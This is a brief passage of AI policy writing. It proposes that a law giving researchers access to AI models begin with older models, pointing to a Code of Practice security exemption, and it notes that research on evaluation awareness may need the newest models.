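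The law could start with older models. The Code of Practice already exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is more capable. Developers would have a weak security case for refusing access to such models. Researchers who need the newest models, for example to study evaluation awareness, would have to wait for a second stage or show why an older model would not be enough.
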